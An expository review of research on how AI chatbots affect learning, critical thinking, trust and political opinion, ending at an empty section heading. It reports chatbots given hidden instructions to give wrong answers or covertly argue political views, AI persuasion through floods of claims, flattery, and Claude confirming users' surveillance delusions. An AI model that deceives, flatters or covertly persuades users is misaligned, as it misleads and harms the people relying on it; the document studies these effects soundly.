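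AI-written teaching material can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. People given ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, and those given no help improved by about 2%. The human tutors' help produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance.

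In *Coach not Crutch* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters, either alone or with an AI tool that rewrote their drafts. Those who used the tool put in less effort than those who practised alone, but wrote better letters a day later without it. People who only saw an AI-written example, with no chance to practise, improved about as much. Other people, asked to predict the outcome, expected practising with AI to hurt learning.

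In a Tennessee trial of more than 6,000 middle-school students using a mathematics practice program, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*) randomly assigned some students to receive AI support. Those students worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. The Turkish trial showed that practice scores are a poor guide to learning, but a tutor that slows students down still differs greatly from a chatbot that lets them finish early.

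Reviews that pool many experiments have mostly been favourable, but they are less informative than their size suggests. In 2025, Ruiqi Deng and colleagues combined 69 studies of ChatGPT and found that it raised academic performance, but they warned about the quality of the tests students took afterwards. If students in some studies could use ChatGPT during the test, the average mixes what they learned with what the chatbot did for them. A 2026 analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant differences between subjects, types of test or versions of the model. It is odd that newer models did no better if students gain from better explanations, but it makes sense if older models could already handle most coursework.

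### What separates help from harm

The usual advice is that AI should give hints and never answers, and most of the trials are consistent with this. The Harvard tutor and the guarded Turkish tutor both withheld solutions. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, on AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, also credits rules that stopped the AI from supplying answers.

The cover letter result doesn't fit, though, because people there learned from seeing a finished letter. A beginner may never have seen a good cover letter, so an example supplies most of what she lacks. A student learning fractions has usually seen the method already and needs to practise it herself until she can do it reliably. AI seems to do harm when it takes over the step that the learner needs to practise. That step depends on the task and on how much the learner already knows. A programmer who has used ten similar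 libraries might lose nothing by having AI write the code for an eleventh.

The trials also differ in what the AI replaced. In Nigeria it was added to students' other activities. At Harvard it replaced a class, and in Turkey students used it for practice they would otherwise have done with a textbook. An AI tutor will look better compared with nothing than with an hour of solving problems, so some of the difference between the encouraging and discouraging trials has little to do with the tutor's design.

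Even a well-designed tutor helps only if students use it. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all introduced study modes, in which their chatbots ask questions and give hints. But students can switch the mode off, or open another chatbot, whenever they would rather have the answer. In the fraction experiments people were free to ask for hints, but most asked for answers, perhaps because their pay didn't depend on learning. Many of the students in Turkey also asked for the answer, even though they had an exam about an hour later that counted towards their grades.

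Liu and colleagues call measures such as having AI ask questions "band-aids" and want developers to train AI systems to care about users' long-term abilities. That would be hard, because a chatbot often can't tell whether someone wants to learn fractions or just needs to halve a recipe. Teachers can tell the difference, and they can also set the exam. The trials make a good case for supervised practice and tests without AI, whichever chatbot students use at home.

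### From weeks to years

None of these trials followed people for long. The fraction experiments took about 15 minutes and the programming experiment about an hour. Barcaui's students had two weeks to prepare and took their test 45 days later. Liu and colleagues argue that if such brief exposure has a measurable effect, the effects of daily use over months or years "may be profound". That is possible, but the experiments can't show it, because a short-term effect could grow, stay the same or disappear. A gap that opened over 11 fraction problems might close after another 11 done alone, and nobody has retested the participants to find out.

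Cash and colleagues expect AI to damage learned skills more than basic abilities such as working memory. Their evidence that basic abilities are resilient comes from brain-training research, in which people who practise a memory game get better at that game but barely improve at anything else.

This argument is reasonable for adults but incomplete for children. Brain-training studies are usually short, whereas schooling lasts for years and, as Cash and colleagues note, does seem to raise basic abilities modestly. Children who have AI do their schoolwork for a decade might therefore end up with lower abilities than they would have had otherwise. Cash and colleagues also leave open whether AI changes people's disposition to think hard. Persistence is part of that disposition, rather than a skill like algebra or a capacity like working memory, so the reassuring evidence from brain training doesn't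 cover it.

In the 2026 analysis of university studies, longer trials did not have significantly different results from shorter ones. This is weak evidence that harm does not build up quickly. But university courses last months at most, and a student who learned less in each of twenty courses could be far behind by the end even if the effect never grew during any course.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why these effects are hard to measure. Controlled trials can measure whether people are acquiring a skill, but only on a small scale. Company records cover millions of users, but they show people using skills they already have (or having AI supply them), not whether anyone is learning. A programmer's output could look excellent for years, and her lack of skill might become apparent only when she had to fix something that AI couldn't.

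A much longer trial would be difficult to run, partly because the AI would change several times before the trial ended. Most of the trials described here used GPT-4 or closely related models, which developers have since far surpassed. The researchers would also need a comparison group that stayed off AI for years, and in their pilot studies Shen and Tamkin could not keep everyone off it for even a single session.

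## Experiments on judgement and belief

The learning trials removed the AI before testing participants. Other experiments leave it available and record what people do with its answers, including the wrong ones. Their results may be more useful to an adult who will always have a chatbot on her phone.

### Trick questions with planted answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" and tested for it in three experiments. In total, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at seven short puzzles. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right one that takes some thought. In a puzzle of this kind, a cup and saucer might cost £11 together, with the cup costing £10 more than the saucer. Many people first think the saucer costs £1, but it costs 50p.

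In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It added a short explanation to each answer.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, even though they opened the chat only about half the time. When they opened it, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80%.

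The 80% figure overstates the harm. The planted errors were mistakes that people tend to make unaided, so many of those who followed the chatbot would have been wrong anyway. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure. If the chatbot made no difference to people who didn't open it, then for every 100 times someone opened it and received a wrong answer from it, people failed about 27 puzzles that they would otherwise have solved, which is still a lot.

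It's also unclear how many people surrendered in the sense of barely checking the chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave count people as having surrendered whenever they opened the chat and followed a wrong answer, which happened on 73% of the occasions when someone consulted a faulty chatbot. But some of these people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The experiments recorded people's answers, which are weak evidence of how hard they thought.

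Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, while their accuracy rose only from 46% to about 51%. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. This may be the most worrying result, because people who feel sure have no reason to check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions about small visual details in films, chosen because AI models reliably invent answers to them. AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy.

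### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33% among people without AI, but it hardly changed how often people with AI opened the chat. Under time pressure, those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, far more than people without AI solved with unlimited time, but 12% when it was wrong.

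The third experiment paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. The psychologist Sam Gilbert, interviewed in Pillay's *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (2026), distinguishes between people's capacity to use a mental skill and their incentive to use it. The result fits that distinction, since people evidently could check more than they usually did. But the experiment changed the pay and the feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered. People using a chatbot at home also rarely learn within seconds that an answer was wrong.

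Pay and feedback also raised the accuracy of people who had no AI, from 42% to 64%. Among people given wrong AI answers, accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. A wrong answer from the chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points without the incentives and by 19 points with them. The difference between those two drops could be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that the incentives made wrong advice less damaging.

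People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoy effortful thinking (which psychologists call need for cognition), did better when the chatbot was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that a low need for cognition was most clearly linked to being easily persuaded.

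### How often the AI has to be right

These figures allow a rough calculation of when access to AI leaves people better off. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, then in the first experiment

accuracy with access = 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

This equals the unaided 45.8% when p is 14.3/39.5, or about 36%. So a chatbot less accurate on these puzzles than its users could still have helped them slightly, because they rejected its wrong answers nearly three times as often as its right ones.

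| Group | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even point rises with people's own ability. A chatbot that was wrong half the time raised accuracy by about 5 points in the first experiment, but lowered it by about 1 point among people with pay and feedback. The break-even point also rises with reliance on the chatbot. In the second experiment, it was about 44% for people who had no time limit and used the chat at least twice. For someone who adopted every answer, it would equal their unaided accuracy.

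The same figures support deferring to a more accurate AI. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people who behaved as they did in the first experiment would solve only 69% of the puzzles, mostly because they often wouldn't open the chat. If they rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, about seven in eight of the answers they rejected would be right.

### Planted errors and real ones

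No current chatbot gets half of such puzzles wrong. Even GPT-4o, an older model, made these mistakes because of its hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave needed a high error rate to have enough mistakes to study. With an error rate of 1%, the 238 people in the first experiment would have faced about 17 wrong answers in total and opened the chat for about nine of them. The experiments therefore show what happens when an AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong in daily life. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw calls them a clean demonstration and not a complete map of AI use.

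The break-even calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, which they probably wouldn't. Like the voter who stopped checking, people who rarely see an error may catch fewer than the 20% of errors that people rejected in the lab. Because real errors cluster in certain topics, a chatbot with high average accuracy could still be below the break-even point on a small county's school board race.

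### Asking early or late

Shaw advises people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer first, then use AI to challenge it. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested a similar approach in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. A chatbot with access to all the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or never.

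The essay score mostly counted valid arguments, with extra points for citing documents and judging how trustworthy they were. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
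| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

People given 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it late. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed. The reversal as a whole was statistically significant, but none of the differences between 30-minute essay scores was, and Zhi and colleagues call the lower scores a trend. Pillay's statement that early use "worsened performance" with 30 minutes is therefore too strong. The evidence on memory is somewhat firmer, since people who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than people who never had it.

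One clear benefit of late access was that, given 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than people who worked alone. The two groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight of the 48 people with late access had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot became available, and then added about two arguments in its favour.

Participants who had the chatbot for the full 30 minutes saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies but used only 4.4 in their essays. Someone who copied its list would have made more valid arguments than the average person in any group. The study suggests that participants stopped looking for their own arguments without making full use of the chatbot's, not that they should have trusted it less. Thinking before asking the chatbot seems sensible for anyone with half an hour and a decision to justify, but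 asking straight away is probably better for someone with ten minutes.

### Prompts that make people think first

Few people will wait 20 minutes before opening a chatbot, so designers have tried building a pause into the software with features called cognitive forcing functions. A program might hide the AI's recommendation until the user has made her own, or ask her why the recommendation might be wrong. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, though people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating.

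In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether short questions could reduce overreliance on AI among 214 people doing writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether the draft was ready, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if one of its steps changed, and some answered both kinds. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both kinds did not help more and may have been worse. Users thought the questions about changed steps were more helpful, so a company that chose features based on customer opinion would have picked the less effective kind.

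Such prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who are also the most prone to surrender. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch, as is often the case with arithmetic but seldom with medical diagnosis.

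### Correcting false beliefs

Conversations with an AI can change how people see the world, sometimes for the better. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that such conversations durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, which would leave a typical participant less convinced than about two-thirds of the comparison group. Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines.

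This is some of the best evidence that AI can make people better informed. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation corrects a false belief or creates one therefore depends heavily on what someone has instructed the AI to argue.

### Agreement and flattery

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* offers some evidence that agreement from a chatbot does not harden people's opinions. An AI talked with people about subjects such as housing and immigration, with instructions either to strengthen or to weaken their views. The weakening conversations made people less confident for up to 21 days, while the strengthening ones had no detectable effect, perhaps because people had already heard the arguments for their own side. But the AI gave people arguments for their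 views rather than praising their judgement. In ordinary use, a chatbot is more likely to flatter its users than to argue with them, and months of praise might have a larger effect.

Flattery could also encourage people to keep using chatbots. Velez and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with one that occasionally argued against a political view its user held. Users of the second chatbot were slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This gives companies a small commercial reason to avoid disagreement, though users may have disliked the unrequested politics more than being contradicted. Shaw told Dolan that he suspects flattery contributes to cognitive surrender, but his experiments did not vary how flattering the chatbot was.

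### Persuasion in open conversation

When used to persuade, AI is now more effective than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again.

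The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and canvassers from a firm that had long fundraised for the charity raised it by 7p.

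The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Those limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims people heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

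When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

Other experiments have also found AI persuasive in politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in a study of 19,145 people. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes a chat of about six minutes that moved American voters' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. But in all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation, and few people would choose to spend a quarter of an hour being argued with.

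### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested AI persuasion in conversations that researchers had not arranged. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent the first four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

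The researchers chose this subject because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. Even so, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 with the open conversation. The 1-point figure could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The covert effect was statistically significant only on the more sensitive three-question scale, and barely so.

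Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because most conversations offered no natural chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app after seeing how rarely the subject came up, but the chatbot still raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Even among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. Passing mentions made a weak argument, with about 54 relevant words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

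Comparing 1 point with 21 exaggerates the long-term difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation minutes after it ended, when some of the covert arguments were already weeks old. If the 21-point effect faded as much as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues tracked, only about 3 points would remain after several months.

### Whether daily use quietly shifts opinion

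These results are good evidence against the simplest version of this fear. A company that secretly told its chatbot to slip a political opinion into unrelated conversations would probably change few minds, and some users would notice. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. Auditors could also catch the company by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

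The results are less reassuring about users who raise a subject themselves, like the voter who asks a chatbot whom to support for the school board. In an earlier test on the same platform, which is closer to her case, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to give either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a user's question seems to be much more persuasive than an unsolicited opinion.

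Such openings are rare in politics. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform during the eight weeks concerned the midterm elections, and the people who discuss politics with a chatbot may be the hardest to persuade. The experiment could also have missed a larger effect. It covered one issue, and the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

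Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if it were real and all in one direction. If half of all voters used chatbots that moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by one point. If popular chatbots leaned in different directions, their effects would partly cancel out.

People ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships far more readily than about elections. They are asking for advice and may have no settled view. The eight-week experiment did not test whether slanted advice on these subjects changes what people believe.

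## What chat records and surveys show

Chatbot companies keep records of what people ask about their health, money and relationships, so researchers can study real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

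### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions go against her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about wildlife. Or she could be short of time and have it draft a public comment that doesn't express what she thinks.

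Researchers can read what the chatbot wrote, but they can seldom tell from a transcript what the user's actual situation was, what her deeper values were or what she did after closing the app. Sharma and colleagues therefore rate conversations for disempowerment potential, not for actual harm. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her own health, but that does her no harm if the doctor acts in her interest.

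Each conversation got three ratings, from none to severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the AI could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
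| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The belief rating depends mostly on what the chatbot told the user, while the other two depend more on how much the user left to the chatbot. Good advice can therefore get a bad rating. For example, a woman who keeps asking whether her partner's behaviour is abusive, is told that it is, and leaves him could get a bad rating for value judgements even if leaving was the right decision.

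Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower people. Someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars still knows where she is and can go where she wants. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. People can also be disempowered without losing any skill. For example, the woman who let an AI write her comment about the forest could still have written one herself.

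This distinction is sensible, though someone who relies on GPS is only safe while it works. It also means the study provides little evidence about the losses measured in the learning trials, because a student who copied every fraction answer from Claude could easily be rated "none" on all three scales.

### How an AI rated the conversations

Claude models rated the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations in which the issue hardly arises, such as most requests for help with code. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,000 or so using written descriptions of each level.

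To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales: the three above and four covering conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, such as the user being in a crisis. Opus's ratings matched the person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is an easy standard to meet, because there are only four levels and a classifier that always answered "moderate" would be within one level of every human rating except "none".

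Fifty conversations are also too few to show how many of the severe ratings were mistakes. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations severe for beliefs, or about 1% of those that passed the first filter. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it read, nearly half of the 1,140 would be wrong. The filter probably missed some cases too. In a separate test, it wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three main scales. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

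### Who had these conversations, and about what

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three scales, as were roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. Software development came up in about 40% of all conversations, but below 1% of those received such a rating. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, because a question about a database seldom involves a value judgement that the user could leave to the AI.

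In the severe cases involving beliefs, Claude mostly agreed with users' existing beliefs and rarely invented facts. Some users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation. In the cases involving actions, users often asked Claude what to say to a partner or love interest and apparently sent its wording unchanged.

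Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted against their values. They found signs of the first in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and of the second in about 1 in 5,600. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot. But the researchers had only a handful of real examples to check this part of the classifier against.

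Even a low rate can mean a lot of conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and Claude's rate of severe belief ratings, 0.076%, would have 76,000 severe conversations every day. These wouldn't all come from new people each day, because someone who thinks her neighbours are spying on her may well raise the subject repeatedly. The rate could be higher for a chatbot that people use less for programming.

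### Why users approve

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. On each of the three scales, conversations rated moderate or severe got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, as expected, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. More worryingly, approval was still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief.

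One would expect this if people can't tell when a chatbot has misled them. It doesn't show that they would have disliked a more careful answer, because nobody offered them one. People may just be grateful for any help with a painful problem, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every topic.

User approval matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. So this part of training probably wasn't pushing Claude towards such replies, but it wasn't doing much to prevent them either.

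### Why the rate rose

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

The rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the new models may have been partly responsible. But it continued over several months, and a change in the model alone should have shown up at once. Anthropic also reports that its newer models have been getting less sycophantic. Personal topics became more common over the year, but the rate also rose within those topics, so this can't be the whole explanation. Users may have grown more comfortable telling a chatbot about their problems.

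The rise could also come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about basic failures and 20 are potentially disempowering. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, the same 20 conversations make up nearly 3% of those rated instead of 2%. Sharma and colleagues can't say how much each explanation contributed, so the trend is weak evidence that chatbots have become more harmful.

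### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys can cover what people do when they are not using a chatbot. In three surveys, people who used or trusted AI more also reported less critical thinking.

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, about their use of AI tools, reliance on digital devices and critical thinking. Heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. Gerlich attributes much of this to cognitive offloading, but the questions meant to measure offloading were largely about search engines and smartphones.

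The critical thinking score also relies on self-ratings. At least five of the questions asked people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare sources or how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Younger people used AI more and scored lower, but the regression table includes education and not age. Almost half the sample had a doctorate. In *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a table that had duplicated another one and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the corrected paper still gives identical figures for the effect of education on two different outcomes, critical thinking scores and how often people do things that require deep thought. These problems make the survey weak evidence.

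*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful study of a smaller sample, 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in AI, how routinely they used it and their coursework habits. Those who used AI one standard deviation more than average reported reflecting on their work 0.66 standard deviations less, thinking critically 0.41 less and wanting to understand the material 0.21 less. Students who were confident with computers, keen on technology and comfortable with risk used AI more and seemed particularly prone to disengage. Neither seniority nor experience with AI appeared to protect students against disengaging.

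In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected more than 900 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. They asked about particular tasks, which people can probably recall more accurately than their general habits. According to a summary by Choudhuri and colleagues, workers with more confidence in AI thought less critically and moved from reasoning towards passively evaluating what the AI had written. Some of this may be sensible, since a worker is likely to trust AI more with an easy task, such as reformatting a list, which needs less thought whoever does it.

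### How the same correlation could arise without harm

The surveys cannot show whether AI use makes people think less or people who think less use more AI. The second possibility is called reverse causation. Suppose AI has no effect on anybody's thinking, but students who dislike hard thinking score lower for reflection and are more likely to use AI every day. Daily users would still have a lower average reflection score than other students.

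| | Enjoy hard thinking | Dislike hard thinking | Average reflection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 30 | 70 | 2.6 |
| Use AI less often | 70 | 30 | 3.4 |

The correlation between daily use and reflection is −0.4, nearly the same as Choudhuri and colleagues found for critical thinking. A researcher who saw only the last column could easily conclude that AI had lowered its users' scores by 0.8 points.

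Self-report could produce the same table even if all 200 students thought equally hard and used AI equally often. If half of them answered frankly and the other half wanted to look diligent, the frank students would be more likely to admit that they use AI every day, and they would rate their reflection 2 where the others claimed 4. Frankness, rather than a dislike of hard thinking, would then explain the numbers. Choudhuri and colleagues tested for such distortions and found no single factor behind most of the answers. That makes an extreme distortion unlikely, but a milder one could still inflate the correlations.

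The randomised trials still found that some ways of using AI reduce learning, and reverse causation could operate at the same time. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students who rely on AI get worse at working alone and so rely on it more. Their data fit such a cycle, but they would also fit if unreflective students simply liked using chatbots.

### What 81,000 users noticed

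For Anthropic's study *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025, and Claude then sorted their answers. When asked how AI could develop in ways they wouldn't want, 16.3% of users raised cognitive atrophy, a decline in skill or critical thinking through reliance on AI. Unreliable answers, lost jobs and loss of human autonomy were more common worries.

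Across the whole interview, 33% of users mentioned that AI helps people learn and 17% mentioned atrophy. The gap was wider for firsthand experience. About 30% of all users had experienced the learning benefit, while 8% had seen atrophy in themselves or someone else.

That is encouraging, but the comparison favours AI in several ways. Anthropic interviewed only people who still used its product, so it missed anyone who had quit because AI was making them lazy. It also asked about hopes before worries. Learning something is easier to notice than losing a skill, and people can be wrong about the benefit too, as students with the guarded tutor were in the Turkish school trial.

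Answers varied by occupation. Among teachers, 24% had seen atrophy firsthand, compared with 16% of students and 4% of people in skilled trades. Of those in skilled trades, 45% reported learning benefits. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, and that students in formal education are more likely to use it as a shortcut. This fits the trials, in which many students with a plain chatbot just asked for the answers. However, the gap between teachers and tradespeople would be large even if atrophy were equally common everywhere, because a teacher with 100 pupils needs to notice only one case, while an electrician may have only herself to observe.

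### What logs and surveys can add to experiments

Experiments are poorly suited to studying rare harms. If each of the 3,160 voters in the eight-week persuasion experiment had held one ordinary conversation with Claude, only two or three would have had a conversation with a severe belief rating. It would also be unethical to produce such cases by having a chatbot confirm people's delusions. Chat logs are the best way to find out how often severe cases occur and in what kind of conversation. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other AI companies could run the same analysis on their own records.

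Logs could also help researchers choose better experiments. Most trials have used fractions, puzzles or political opinions, but the highest ratings in the Claude study came from conversations about relationships. Researchers could recruit people who are about to send a difficult message and randomly give them either a finished draft or questions about what they want to convey. A month later, the researchers could ask participants whether they regret what they sent.

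The Claude study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone's thinking changed over time. Gerlich surveyed people only once, as did Choudhuri and colleagues, and both papers recommend research that follows the same people over time. Researchers could, for example, test 1,000 students in September and again in May. If AI weakens thinking, heavy users should fall behind classmates who did equally well in September. If reverse causation explains the correlation, students who did badly in September should take up AI faster than higher-scoring classmates who used it just as little at the time. The researchers would need to test students without AI rather than ask them to rate themselves, because some students would answer more frankly than others, which would distort both sets of results.

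Sharma and colleagues cite randomised trials by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues and by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues that followed people through sustained use of AI. Neither found discernible long-term benefits to psychological or social well-being. In Luettgau's trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice but were no happier for it. The researchers were not studying how AI use affects thinking, and their results leave that question open, since a person's ability to decide without the chatbot could improve or decline while her well-being stayed the same.

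## What workplaces and public knowledge show

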